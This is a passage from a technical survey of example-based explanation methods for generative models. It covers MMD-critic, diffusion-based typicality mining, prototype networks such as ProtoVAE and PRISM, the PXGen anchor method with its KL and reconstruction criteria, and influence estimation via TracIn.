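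The witness function can also compare a model's outputs with its training data without using prototypes. Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, did this with a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early kind of generative neural network, trained on MNIST. They generated 3,000 digits, choosing in advance which digit each should be, and compared them with real digits of the same class. They then looked at the images nearest to the function's extremes, where the model produced too many or too few similar ones.

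Random outputs looked like digits, and Lloyd and Ghahramani say it was hard to see anything systematically wrong with them. The extremes showed that the model sometimes drew the wrong digit. To check whether this was due to one unlucky training run, they trained 1,500 such models and took one output from each. The same kind of error appeared, such as a 0 in place of a 7 or a 5 in place of an 8. A deeper network made almost no such errors, but the 2s, 3s, 7s and 8s it over-represented had strokes that faded in and out, unlike the real digits it under-represented.

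This seems the most useful form of criticism for a generative model, because it finds faults that nobody has specified in advance. But the similarity averages become unreliable in high dimensions, so Lloyd and Ghahramani first reduced each image to two numbers, and the test would miss any fault that leaves those numbers unchanged. The test also tends to miss rare cases. When they fitted a bell curve to 66 historical measurements of the speed of light while ignoring two outliers, the test found nothing wrong with the fit.

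The kernel matters as much here as the similarity measure did for consensus outputs, and raw pixel distance is again crude. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* tunes the kernel to maximize the test's chance of detecting a difference. Xplique's *MMDCritic*, a software implementation, can compute similarity from the features inside the model under study. The selection then depends on which examples have similar features in that model, even when the pool is a fixed dataset.

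### What is typical of a place or a decade

A conditional diffusion model, which generates images to match a label or caption, can itself measure which images go with which label. Siglidis, Holynski and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Data Mining Tools*, start from a simple idea. If the label "France" helps the model remove noise from a picture of a street corner, something in that picture is typical of France. They define the typicality of an image x for a label c as

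T(x | c) = average over ε and t of [ L(x, ε, t, no label) − L(x, ε, t, c) ]

Here L is the squared error of the model's noise prediction, ε is the noise and t is the noise level. For a dataset of cars, the two captions are "A car from the 1920s" and "A car". A high value means that including the decade in the caption makes the prediction much more accurate.

The measure picks out features that distinguish one label from the rest, which may be rare even among images with that label, so it has little to do with the typical set. A wheel appears in nearly every photograph of a car, but its score is near zero if knowing the decade doesn't help the model draw it.

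The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, on the dataset with its labels.
2. Compute typicality for every region of the images.
3. Take the five most typical non-overlapping patches from each image, and keep the top 1,000 overall.
4. Sort these patches into 32 clusters, using features from the model.

It never compares all pairs of images, so it can handle large collections. The largest in the study had 1.8 million photographs.

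In 10,130 photographs of cars, the typical patches included running boards for the 1920s and large grilles on the side of the engine for the 1930s. Headlights and body shapes ranked high in most decades. The results for the 1980s split between the rounded French 2CV and square American cars, which a single "most typical" car would have hidden. Among 24,874 portraits, the method found aviator glasses in the 1920s and military hats in the 1940s. In street-view images from ten countries, it found utility poles, bollards and details of buildings, much like the clues shared on advice websites for GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where a street photograph was taken.

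Some of the finds were artefacts. The method rated marks from the printing or scanning of old photographs as highly typical of their period, and processing glitches in street-view images, which GeoGuessr players also use, as highly typical of their country. The model had learned a real association between the label and the pixels, but it concerned cameras and scanners rather than countries and decades. The 2CV may be a milder case. It first appeared in 1948, so its prominence in the results for the 1980s probably reflects which photographs the collection contains.

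Fine-tuning also makes the examples reflect the new dataset more than what Stable Diffusion had previously learned. Before fine-tuning, the typical patches reflected biases in the model's original training data. When Siglidis and colleagues used the original model to turn a French road into a Thai one, it produced a river. After fine-tuning, the model kept the road.

### Prototypes built into the model

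All of these methods choose examples after training. Some models instead learn prototypes during training and use them to compute their outputs, so the prototypes are part of the model.

Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoVAE*, built an image classifier around a VAE. Each class has several prototypes, five per digit for MNIST, and each prototype is a latent vector that the decoder can turn into a picture. The model encodes an image as a latent vector z and computes its similarity to every prototype φ:

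similarity(z, φ) = log [ (‖z − φ‖² + 1) / (‖z − φ‖² + ε) ]

with ε a small constant. A linear layer then adds up the similarities, with learned weights, to score each class. Besides classification and reconstruction errors, the loss includes a KL term that draws the encoded images of a class toward its prototypes. A last term pushes prototypes of the same class in different directions, since otherwise all five might settle on the centre of the class. On CIFAR-10 the model reached 84.6% accuracy, against 83.9% for an ordinary classifier with the same encoder.

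Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGMVAE*, argue that ProtoVAE's prototypes represent the data poorly. ProtoVAE weights the KL term by similarity, and the two work against each other because the KL is already low when the similarity is high. In their tests, ProtoVAE's prototypes bunched in small parts of the latent space. Their model replaces the VAE's usual single Gaussian prior with a mixture of Gaussians and uses the centre of each component as a prototype. No prototype is assigned to a class in advance. The model classifies an image from the probabilities that it belongs to each component.

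One comparison of ProtoVAE and ProtoGMVAE used MNIST with only two labels, odd and even, and 20 prototypes. Most of ProtoVAE's prototypes decoded to abstract shapes, while ProtoGMVAE's decoded to recognisable digits and covered all ten digits.

In this test, ProtoVAE needed latent vectors that separate odd digits from even ones, but nothing forced those vectors to lie where real digits lie. Its prototypes helped explain the classification but were useless as pictures of the data. ProtoGMVAE's prototypes show that the model had grouped images by shape, although the labels never mentioned individual digits. ProtoGMVAE lost some accuracy, however, scoring 82.0% on CIFAR-10 against 84.6% for ProtoVAE. And because each of its prototypes is the centre of a Gaussian, the decoded picture may be unlike most members of its group, just as an ordinary VAE's decoded origin may be unlike its normal output.

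For language models, Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, introduced a design called PRISM. An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state z, and multiplies it by a matrix W to score every possible next token. PRISM compares z with a bank of learned prototypes and keeps only the few most similar ones. It then writes z as a weighted sum of those prototypes p plus a remainder r, so that the scores become

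scores = W r + Σᵢ aᵢ (W pᵢ)

where aᵢ is the similarity between z and prototype i. Each prototype has a fixed "signature", W pᵢ, which shows which tokens it makes more or less likely. In a children's story in which a broken thing can be fixed "with a little", the model favoured words such as "help", "glue", "love" and "patience", and the formula shows how much each active prototype added to each word.

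Training pulls every prototype toward the hidden state of some real piece of text and every hidden state toward some prototype. It also penalises a large remainder. Ley and colleagues did not require each prototype to match a single training example, because the same context can continue in many ways. A prototype is therefore the centre of a neighbourhood of contexts, and readers interpret it by looking at the nearest ones. Models trained this way, with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, matched ordinary models on standard tests or came within 2.5 percentage points of them.

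PRISM's prototypes support stronger claims about learned concepts than examples chosen afterwards, because one can switch a prototype off and see what changes. Ley and colleagues removed unwanted behaviours this way without further training. But when the remainder r dominates, the prototypes explain little of the prediction. The prototypes' readable names are also limited. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, wrote them from each prototype's signature and summaries of its nearest contexts, and Ley and colleagues say they summarise only surface behaviour.

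### The pool shapes the apparent concept

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that naming a concept from the examples that activate it most is risky. BERT is a language model trained to fill in hidden words and is not normally used to generate text. The researchers fed it 624,712 sentences from four collections and, for a given unit in its last layer, looked at the ten sentences in each collection that gave the highest values.

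For unit 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages were about historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Someone who saw only one collection would have formed a clear and confident idea of what the unit does, but that idea would have depended on which collection they saw.

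Unit 221 was typical. Two annotators looked at 25 randomly chosen units and both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. Each unit showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the collections. Random directions, which mix many units in arbitrary proportions, produced patterns about as often as single units did (82%). So a clear pattern in the top examples isn't evidence that the model uses that unit for anything in particular.

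Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, so the highest-scoring sentences differ from one collection to the next. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten often share a topic whatever the direction measures. People are also quick to see patterns, with one annotator reporting 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

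Some concepts were consistent across collections. The researchers checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily as a unit's value increased. Within a single collection, it did for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so BERT does seem to have some general directions, but most of the apparent ones were local to one collection.

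PRISM's names can have the same problem to the extent that they rest on nearby contexts from one body of text. The signatures are safer because they depend only on the model's weights. A simple check would be to name each prototype twice, once from web text and once from novels, and trust the name only if the two agree. Likewise, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. When summarizing a model's own outputs, the equivalent check is to vary the prompts, since one set of prompts also gives a narrow pool of outputs.

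### The same prototypes, different behaviour

Even accurate prototypes may not determine what a model does. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows this for image classifiers that justify a decision by presenting the prototypes most similar to the image.

Their example distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes. The table gives the weight of each prototype for each species and its similarity to two images:

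| Prototype | Emperor weight | Royal weight | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The classifier labels image 1 "royal" because its royal score is 115 and its emperor score is 47. The explanation shows the most similar prototype, the royal beak. Image 2 has the same top prototype, with the same similarity of 8, and the same royal score, but its emperor score is 137, so the classifier labels it "emperor". The explanation "because it has a royal beak" would fit both images.

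Soria and colleagues propose abductive explanations, which are sets of facts about an image such that every image for which they hold gets the same class. They prefer sets in which every fact is needed for this guarantee. In the penguin example, scores of 8 for the royal beak, 1 for the emperor beak and 3 for the neck patch are enough, provided that no other similarity exceeds 8. The score for the emperor class is then at least 24 points below the score for the royal class. An explanation listing only the few best matches would leave out the fact that the emperor beak is practically absent.

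Checking such guarantees generally takes a lot of computation. Soria and colleagues use geometry to reduce it. If an image part lies very close to one prototype, and the distance between that prototype and a second one is known, the triangle inequality limits how close the part can be to the second. These limits bound the class scores without a separate search over all possible images.

The work concerns classifiers, and a generative model has no single class to guarantee, but PRISM has a similar gap. Two contexts can share their most active prototype but differ in the others or in the remainder, and so lead to different next words. The gap also exists for whole distributions. MMD-critic chose the zeros at 3 and 11 degrees whether or not the pool included the zero at 22 degrees. Two models could therefore have the same prototypes even if one produces a strongly slanted zero an eighth of the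 time and the other never does. In this case the criticisms would differ.

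## Anchor samples and the model's "agreeable" examples

PXGen, a method by Huang and colleagues, takes images that a trained model did not produce, called anchors, and sorts them by how well the model handles them. Prototypes chosen from the model's own outputs cannot show how it treats such images. Anchors that pass both of the method's tests are called agreeable samples.

### How PXGen works

In the first of PXGen's three phases, the user supplies the model, a set of anchors and the criteria for scoring them. An anchor can be anything the model accepts as input. An intrinsic criterion measures something inside the model. For a VAE, it is the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution for the anchor and the prior. An extrinsic criterion compares the anchor with the model's output for it, using squared error or FID. Users can replace any of these with criteria that suit their purpose.

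The second phase scores every anchor on two criteria. To set the threshold for each criterion, PXGen generates some images with the model, runs them back through it and takes their highest score. Higher scores are worse, so an anchor passes a criterion if its score is no higher than the threshold. PXGen then sorts the anchors into four groups by which criteria they pass.

The third phase picks a few anchors from a group to show, using rules such as k-center or k-dispersion. A group may contain thousands of images, so this choice affects what the reader sees.

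FID compares two sets of images, and Huang and colleagues do not explain how they compute it for a single anchor. They may compare a set containing only the anchor with a set containing only its reconstruction. A single image has no spread, so the covariance term would disappear and FID would become the squared distance between the two images' Inception features. That is a reasonable measure of similarity, and probably a better one than pixel error, but the usual standards for a good FID would not apply to it.

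This invented example has three anchors for a model trained on zeros. To keep the arithmetic short, each image has four pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and each latent vector has two positions. The highest scores among the model's own outputs are a KL of 4.0 and a mean squared error of 0.05.

| Anchor | μ | σ | KL | Pixel differences | MSE | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slanted zero | 0.8, −0.5 | 0.3, 0.4 | 1.69 | 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.1 | 0.0075 | Low KL, low error |
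| A seven | 1.0, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.7, 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2525 | Low KL, high error |
| A one | 3.0, −2.0 | 0.2, 0.3 | 8.38 | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.0050 | High KL, low error |

For the zero, the first latent position contributes ½(0.8² + 0.3² − ln 0.3² − 1) = 1.07 to the KL, and the second contributes 0.62. The squared pixel differences total 0.03, or 0.0075 per pixel. The zero passes both tests, so it is an agreeable sample. The encoder puts the seven in an ordinary part of the latent space, but the decoder produces a different image from it. The decoder reproduces the digit one almost perfectly, but from a latent vector that the model would rarely sample. The fourth group, with high KL and high error, might contain an image of random noise.

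An older explanation method uses "anchor" in a different sense. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a classifier's decision with an if-then rule. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the classifier almost always predicts a positive review. The method tests this rule by keeping those two words, replacing others at random and counting how often the prediction stays the same. The rule qualifies as an anchor if the prediction holds in at least, say, 95% of cases. Among qualifying rules, the method gives priority to those that apply to more inputs.

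An anchor in that sense is a condition on the input with a measured success rate, whereas an anchor in PXGen is a whole image whose scores give no such guarantee about similar images. The rules can also explain some generated text if the user names a feature of it. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues found which English words made a translation system choose "Esta" as the Portuguese for "This". PXGen doesn't need a named feature, which helps when nobody knows what to look for.

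### What Huang and colleagues found

The first demonstration used the model trained on zeros, with the remaining MNIST training images, about 56,000, as anchors. The unseen zeros among them are a useful control, because a model that has learned zeros in general should handle them about as well as the zeros it trained on.

The results for the other digits are more surprising, and Huang and colleagues name two of them. In "model delusion", the decoder turns one of these digits into something like a zero. In "aligned conception", the model reproduces one of them well, as though it fitted what the model had learned about zeros. For instance, a six with a large loop has much in common with a zero.

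These names describe the model as if it held beliefs. The experiment shows that some digits have a poor reconstruction that resembles a zero, while others have a good one. Whether these results reveal a concept depends on what the two scores measure.

The second demonstration used a Soft-IntroVAE trained on pictures of cars. This VAE variant adds adversarial training, as in a GAN. The encoder learns to give generated images a higher loss than real ones, while the decoder learns to generate images that make this difficult. The procedure therefore isn't limited to handwritten digits or standard VAEs, although this model still has an encoder and a decoder.

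Huang and colleagues also tested whether their scores can find representative training samples. They added the KL and the squared error to get what they call each sample's anchor value. They then retrained models on training sets chosen with the scores and measured the results with FID. They compared PXGen with VAE-TracIn, a method from Kong and Chaudhuri's *Understanding Instance-based Interpretability of Variational Auto-Encoders* (2021). VAE-TracIn uses gradients computed at several saved stages of training to estimate how much each training sample influenced the model. Huang and colleagues report that PXGen finds representative samples well by comparison and is about a hundred times faster.

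### "Agreeable" means low loss

The anchor value is nearly the same thing as the loss that the VAE was trained to minimise. Kong and Chaudhuri write the loss for an image as the KL multiplied by a weight β, plus the squared error multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. *Batch norm with entropic regularization turns deterministic autoencoders into generative models* (2020) gives the simpler form:

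loss(x) = ‖reconstruction − x‖² + β · KL

The anchor value adds the same two quantities, so it is the VAE's loss with a particular choice of weights. It follows from the formulas alone that an agreeable sample is an image on which both parts of the loss are low. PXGen therefore finds the images on which a model does well at the task it was trained for.

The weights can still change the ranking. With the mean squared error, the three invented anchors have values of 1.70 for the zero, 1.59 for the seven and 8.38 for the one, so the seven ranks first even though the decoder failed to draw it. If we sum the squared pixel errors instead of averaging them, the values are 1.72, 2.34 and 8.40, and the zero ranks first.

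The effect is larger for real images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so averaging the error over pixels instead of summing it makes it 784 times smaller. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the mean squared error cannot exceed 1, while the KL is often around 10, so the anchor value would be little more than the KL. The four groups avoid this problem by keeping the two scores separate, which is a good reason to prefer them to the single number.

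Agreeable samples are also roughly the images to which the VAE gives a high likelihood, because they are linked to the loss, which bounds an image's log-probability with suitable weights. Such images need not resemble what the model produces.

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) measured this problem in VAEs in *Likelihood Regret*. They trained a VAE on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and gave it handwritten digits. Unseen clothing averaged 3.20 bits per dimension and the digits 2.18. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood, so the digits had the higher likelihood. When likelihood was used to detect foreign images, the AUROC was only 0.165, where chance is 0.5.

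For a VAE trained on MNIST, however, Xiao and colleagues report that every method they tried separated foreign images almost perfectly. Their decoders modelled pixel values differently from a squared-error decoder, so the exact figures may not apply to one. The zeros model may well be a favourable case for PXGen, and models trained on clothing or photographs would probably have more foreign images among their agreeable samples.

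### What the retraining test supports

If agreeable training samples are low-loss training samples, the retraining test checks whether low-loss samples make a good small training set. The definition doesn't guarantee that they do. A model could have a low loss on a handful of very simple zeros that don't represent the rest, and a new model trained on them would produce too narrow a range of outputs. A good FID after retraining is evidence that the chosen zeros cover the main features of the data, at least as far as averages and covariances of Inception features can show.

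Retraining on selected zeros cannot explain why the model reproduced a digit other than zero, or show whether "conception" is the right word for it. Even for the training samples, the most informative comparison would be with a random selection of the same size, since a few hundred random zeros already represent the whole set fairly well.

The comparison with VAE-TracIn is harder to interpret because the two methods measure different things. VAE-TracIn estimates how the model's loss on one image would change if a given training image were missing. PXGen measures how well the finished model handles an image, whatever the cause. An image can have a low loss because the model trained on it or because it resembles thousands of others.

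A ranking of training samples by anchor value should partly agree with a ranking by self-influence, which is a sample's influence on its own loss. Kong and Chaudhuri found that self-influence tends to be large when that loss is large. Samples with low self-influence tended to share similar shapes or backgrounds, while those with high self-influence were hard to recognise or high in contrast. Someone who only wants the ordinary-looking training images may therefore not need VAE-TracIn, but someone who wants to know where a particular output came from still does.

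PXGen is probably much faster for such a task, because it needs only the finished model and one pass per anchor, while VAE-TracIn needs gradients at several saved stages of training. But Huang and colleagues give no timings for the hundredfold speed-up, which must depend on the sizes involved. They put PXGen's running time at O(n²) for n anchors, so doubling the anchors roughly quadruples the work. The quadratic part presumably comes from comparing anchors with each other when selecting examples, and 56,000 anchors make about 1.6 billion pairs. Kong and Chaudhuri give VAE-TracIn a running time proportional to the number of samples, saved stages and parameters, so it is slow for a large network, but doubling the samples only doubles the work.

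### A low KL can mean that the encoder recorded nothing

PXGen treats a low KL divergence as a sign that an image fits the model, but the KL is also zero when the encoder returns the prior and records nothing about the image. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes this as the result of minimising the KL alone. Researchers call it posterior collapse when it happens to a whole model.

An image that the encoder places precisely has a higher KL. Suppose the encoder places an image of a zero at the exact centre of a two-dimensional latent space, with μ = 0 and σ = 0.1 in both dimensions. Its KL is 3.6, all of it due to the precision. By this criterion, the model appears to handle the image worse than one it ignored.

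*S2WTM* (2025) sets out a decomposition that shows what the KL measures on average:

average KL = information about the image in the latent vector + mismatch with the prior

The mismatch is the difference between the prior and the distribution of latent vectors across all images. If the two match, the average KL is the amount of information the encoder records. A low average can therefore mean that the latent vectors as a whole match the prior, that they contain little information, or both.

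In *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, Song, Kim and Lee (2025) report an average KL of 8.7 for an ordinary VAE on MNIST, and 32.4 when they reduced the weight on the KL to a tenth. So digits that a VAE has learned well do not usually have a KL near zero, and the usual value depends heavily on how the model was trained. An anchor with a KL of 0.5 would be unusual in the ordinary VAE, but a threshold that rejects only high values would accept it.

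Song and colleagues also point out that a decoder can reproduce some images with almost no latent information, while others need a lot. A simple, average-looking zero may have a low KL because it needs little latent information, so it would be wrong to reject every anchor with a low KL.

The squared error reveals most of the bad cases. If the latent vector contains nothing about the anchor, the decoder can reproduce the anchor only by chance or because it looks like the model's average output. This objection is therefore fairly weak for agreeable samples, but it does apply to anchors with low KL and high error, such as the invented seven. The encoder may have placed such an image among the zeros or recorded almost nothing about it, and in both cases the decoder would draw a zero.

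The values of μ and σ distinguish these two cases. If σ is near 1 in nearly every position, the encoder recorded little about the image. If σ is small and μ lies close to the latent vectors of real zeros, the encoder treated the image like those zeros. A simpler check is to decode several latent vectors drawn for the same anchor. They should produce nearly the same zero if the encoder placed the image precisely, and a variety of zeros if it did not.

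What Huang and colleagues call delusion also has a more mechanical explanation. Bozkurt, Esmaeili and colleagues (2018), in *Can VAEs Generate Novel Examples?*, show that an ideal decoder of unlimited capacity outputs a weighted average of training images, with more weight on those nearby in the latent space. They hypothesise that a large VAE would therefore behave much like a lookup of the nearest training image. If the zeros model worked this way, it would turn a seven into a zero because it had only zeros to return. Comparing the reconstruction with the nearest training zeros would help test this.

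### Good reconstructions of foreign images

A good reconstruction seems to be stronger evidence that an image fits a model. Many systems for detecting faults or intrusions rely on a similar assumption. They train an autoencoder (an encoder and decoder without the VAE's random latent vector or KL term) on normal data and treat a high reconstruction error as a sign of an abnormality. But *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) warns that this assumption is not generally reliable and that researchers still do not understand well enough when it fails. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) likewise advises against reading the error as a calibrated probability that an input is abnormal.

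*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that the assumption can fail completely in simple networks. Suppose all the training data are pairs of equal numbers, such as (1, 1) and (2, 2). An autoencoder can store each pair as a single number and reproduce the pair exactly. A linear autoencoder that does this will also reproduce (1000, 1000) exactly, although that point is far from the training data. In higher dimensions, it will reproduce every point on the flat surface it has learned, however far the point is from the training data.

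Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in networks trained on MNIST with latent vectors of only two numbers. They searched the latent space of one network, trained on fours, fives and sevens, and decoded a point at (−4.2, −5.2), far from the training images. The resulting image shared some features with the three digits but did not clearly resemble any of them. The network reconstructed it with an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. Another network, trained on zeros and ones, reconstructed a mixture of the two with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for training images.

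These images were constructed deliberately, and a natural collection of anchors might contain nothing like them. The failures also varied with the choice of digits and the random starting point, and some disappeared after one round of training and came back after the next. In one case the low-error region contained diagonal 1s, which were rare in the training data but still valid 1s, so generalising beyond the training images is sometimes what a user wants.

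The KL criterion should help with one of these failures. In a VAE, a latent vector centred at (−4.2, −5.2) would have a KL of at least 22 from its means alone, so PXGen would probably exclude the image from the agreeable group. The mixture of a zero and a one came from (0.535, −0.353), where the means would add only 0.2 to the KL. A plain autoencoder does not tie its latent vectors to a prior, so these figures only illustrate how a VAE would score the same positions. Still, they suggest that PXGen is better at excluding images beyond the training data than images that fall between familiar ones.

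*OCGAN* (Perera, Nallapati and Xiang, 2019) describes the experiment most similar to the zeros experiment. An autoencoder trained only on eights also reconstructed ones, fives, sixes and nines well. To find out why, Perera et al. decoded points along a path between two eights in the latent space. Some of the resulting images looked like the digit one. The encoder mapped a real image of that digit to a point near these, so the decoder could reproduce it.

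This gives a plainer account of what "aligned conception" might be. Training requires the decoder to draw the training digits but doesn't fully determine what it draws between them, and some of those shapes happen to match other digits. Perera and colleagues add that detectors trained on simple digits such as zeros usually do better than those trained on eights, so repeating the zeros experiment with eights should let more foreign digits pass.

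Another explanation is that the network learns to copy any input. Bouman and Heskes review this idea and the reply that a short enough latent vector prevents it. Their own failures occurred with two latent numbers, so general copying cannot be the whole explanation. Models with long latent vectors may still copy, and a user can check for this by adding control anchors such as letters, scribbles and pictures of clothing. If the model reproduces the scribbles as well as the sixes, its good sixes are not evidence of anything special about sixes and zeros.

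A VAE allows a more direct test, with the KL as a rough measure of rarity. If the encoder's distribution for an image covers a fraction f of the prior, the KL is about −ln f, so a KL of 8.7 means about one draw in 6,000. If a foreign digit passes both criteria with that KL, the model should produce something like it about once in 6,000 outputs, or more often if nearby latent vectors give similar images. One could generate 50,000 images and look for it. If it appears, the anchor has revealed a rare output that a few hundred samples would probably have missed, which is a more useful finding than a claim about the model's conception of a zero.

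Xiao and colleagues offer a better intrinsic criterion for detecting foreign images. Their method keeps the decoder fixed, adjusts μ and σ to fit a single image, and measures how much this improves the lower bound on the log-likelihood. The improvement should be small for a familiar kind of image, because the encoder already does nearly as well as possible. It is usually larger for a foreign one. The method raised the AUROC from 0.165 to 0.999 in the test with clothing and digits, and from 0.161 to 0.876 with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, but it reached only about 0.71 for photographs of faces.

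PXGen lets users choose their own criteria, so they could use this one. Xiao and colleagues report that it takes less than 0.3 seconds per image, so 56,000 anchors would take less than five hours.

### Thresholds that move

The thresholds depend on sample size, because the highest score in a sample can rise but never fall as outputs are added. About one new output in 101 will exceed the maximum of 100 outputs, but only about one in 10,001 will exceed the maximum of 10,000. A larger sample can therefore move anchors into the agreeable group even though the model hasn't changed. A single bad output can also set the threshold for every anchor.

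A percentile would solve this. If the threshold is the score that 99% of outputs stay below, drawing more outputs makes it more precise without pushing it up. A lower limit would also make sense for the KL, for the reasons given above.

Another weakness of using outputs as the reference is that a threshold based on them may partly measure the encoder's mistakes. Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder*, show that an ordinary VAE does not consistently map a generated image back to the latent values that produced it. When they encoded and decoded a coloured digit repeatedly, the image drifted. This can happen because the training loss constrains the encoder only on training images, not on generated ones.

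The Soft-IntroVAE could be worse in this respect because its encoder learns to give generated images a higher loss. If any of that difference remains after training, thresholds taken from generated images will be looser than thresholds taken from real cars. Held-out real images would be a safer reference for both models. They are already available for the zeros model, since about 2,000 of the anchors are unseen zeros.

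With so many anchors, a small change in a threshold matters. If 1% of the 54,000 foreign digits passed, those 540 images would be more than enough to fill a page with striking examples. A reader would learn more from the share of each digit in each of the four groups, with the examples as illustrations.

### Models without an encoder

Huang and colleagues say that PXGen treats the model as a black box and can be applied to GANs, VAEs and diffusion models. The general framework fits that description, but the criteria in their demonstrations require more than access to an image generator's outputs. Computing the KL requires μ and σ, which come from inside the model, and the squared error requires a way to turn an anchor into an output. Each other type of model would need its own replacements for these criteria. The replacements below are suggestions and have not been tested with PXGen.

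For a GAN, one can search for the latent vector whose image is closest to the anchor. Perera and colleagues mention earlier work that did this by following gradients back through the generator. The remaining difference between the images would be the extrinsic criterion. But the search can get stuck, so a large difference may reflect a failed search rather than a limit of the generator. The search also yields a single latent vector rather than a distribution, so the KL is undefined. The vector's distance from the origin could replace it, but a small distance wouldn't mean the vector is typical, because in many dimensions normally distributed vectors lie in a shell around the origin and not near it. Computing the gradients requires access to the generator's parameters, so this version isn't black-box either.

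For a diffusion model, the intrinsic criterion could be the error in predicting noise added to the anchor, and the extrinsic criterion could be the difference between the anchor and the denoised image. Both depend on the amount of noise, so a user would have to report results at several noise levels. The model will return almost any image nearly unchanged when very little noise is added, but even a familiar image will come back as a different picture when a great deal is added.

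For a language model, the obvious intrinsic criterion is the average log-probability of the anchor's tokens, which is again the training loss. There is no natural reconstruction to compare with the anchor. One could give the model the first half of a text and compare its continuation with the second half, but many good texts have more than one good continuation. Asking a chatbot to repeat the text would mainly test whether it follows instructions.

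Providers of closed language models often do not reveal the probability their model assigns to a text the user supplies. An outsider would then have only samples, and could measure how similar the anchor is to the closest of many outputs for a suitable prompt. This method loses most of what PXGen adds, because it can recognise only content that the model has already produced.

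## Training samples that influenced the model

Prototypes and anchors show how a finished model behaves, but not which training images made it behave that way. If the zeros model reproduces a strongly slanted zero well, it may have learned to do so from one slanted zero among its 4,000 training images or from several hundred. Influence methods estimate how the model would differ if it had been trained without a given image.

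### Removing one sample

Kong and Chaudhuri define the influence of a training sample xᵢ on a sample z as

influence(xᵢ, z) = ℓ(z; X without xᵢ) − ℓ(z; X)

Here X is the training set, and ℓ(z; X) is the loss on z of a model trained on X. If the influence is positive, leaving out xᵢ makes the model worse on z, and xᵢ is called a proponent of z. Otherwise xᵢ is an opponent. The sample z can be an unseen image, an output or a training sample. When z is xᵢ itself, the influence is called self-influence.

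The idea comes from classifiers, where the loss depends on a label. UCSD ML, a machine learning blog from UC San Diego, gives the example of a cat that looks unlike every training image except one. Without that image, the classifier would probably misclassify the cat. A generative model doesn't predict a label, so Kong and Chaudhuri look for the training samples that most increase the likelihood of z, or most reduce the loss on z when the likelihood is not available. Influence in this sense explains why a model fits an image well, which is not quite the same as explaining why the model generated it.

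### An example with four zeros

The definition is easy to apply to a kernel density estimator, a simple model that puts a small bell curve on each training point and averages the curves. Retraining it without a point only requires removing that point's curve. Suppose four training zeros slant by 0, 1, 2 and 6 degrees, each curve has a standard deviation of 1 degree, and the loss is −ln p(z). The table gives each training zero's self-influence and its influence on an unseen zero that slants by 2.5 degrees.

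| Training zero | Influence on the zero at 2.5° | Self-influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.25 | 0.57 |
| 1° | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| 2° | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| 6° | −0.29 | 7.70 |

At 2.5 degrees, the four curves reach 0.04, 0.32, 0.88 and 0.002 of their peak height, an average of 0.313. The zero at 2 degrees is the strongest proponent because it is the nearest. Without it, the other three curves average 0.124, so its influence is ln(0.313/0.124) = 0.93.

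The zero at 6 degrees is an opponent even though its curve barely reaches 2.5 degrees. Removing it makes each remaining curve count for a third of the total instead of a quarter, which raises the density at 2.5 degrees. So a sample can be an opponent of z just by taking up probability elsewhere.

The same zero has by far the highest self-influence. No other curve covers its position, so removing it cuts the density there by a factor of about 2,200. The zero at 1 degree has the lowest self-influence, because neighbours on both sides make up for much of its absence.

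Kong and Chaudhuri show that, for kernel density estimators in general, the strongest proponents are the nearest points and self-influence is highest where the density is lowest. A Gaussian mixture model behaves differently because it fits one bell curve to a whole cluster. A point far from the cluster's centre shifts and widens that curve, so removing that point can raise the likelihood of other points in the cluster. Strong opponents of z can therefore come from its own cluster.

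### TracIn: following the loss through training

Retraining a large neural network once for every training sample would take far too long. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces a shortcut called TracIn, which tracks how the loss on z changes whenever a training step uses xᵢ.

A training step on xᵢ moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(xᵢ). Here η is the step size, and the gradient ∇ℓ(xᵢ) lists how fast the loss on xᵢ rises as each parameter increases. If the step is small, the loss on z falls by about η∇ℓ(xᵢ)·∇ℓ(z). TracIn computes such products only at a few saved stages of training, called checkpoints. Kong and Chaudhuri leave out η and write

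TracIn(xᵢ, z) = Σ_c ∇ℓ(xᵢ; θ_c) · ∇ℓ(z; θ_c)

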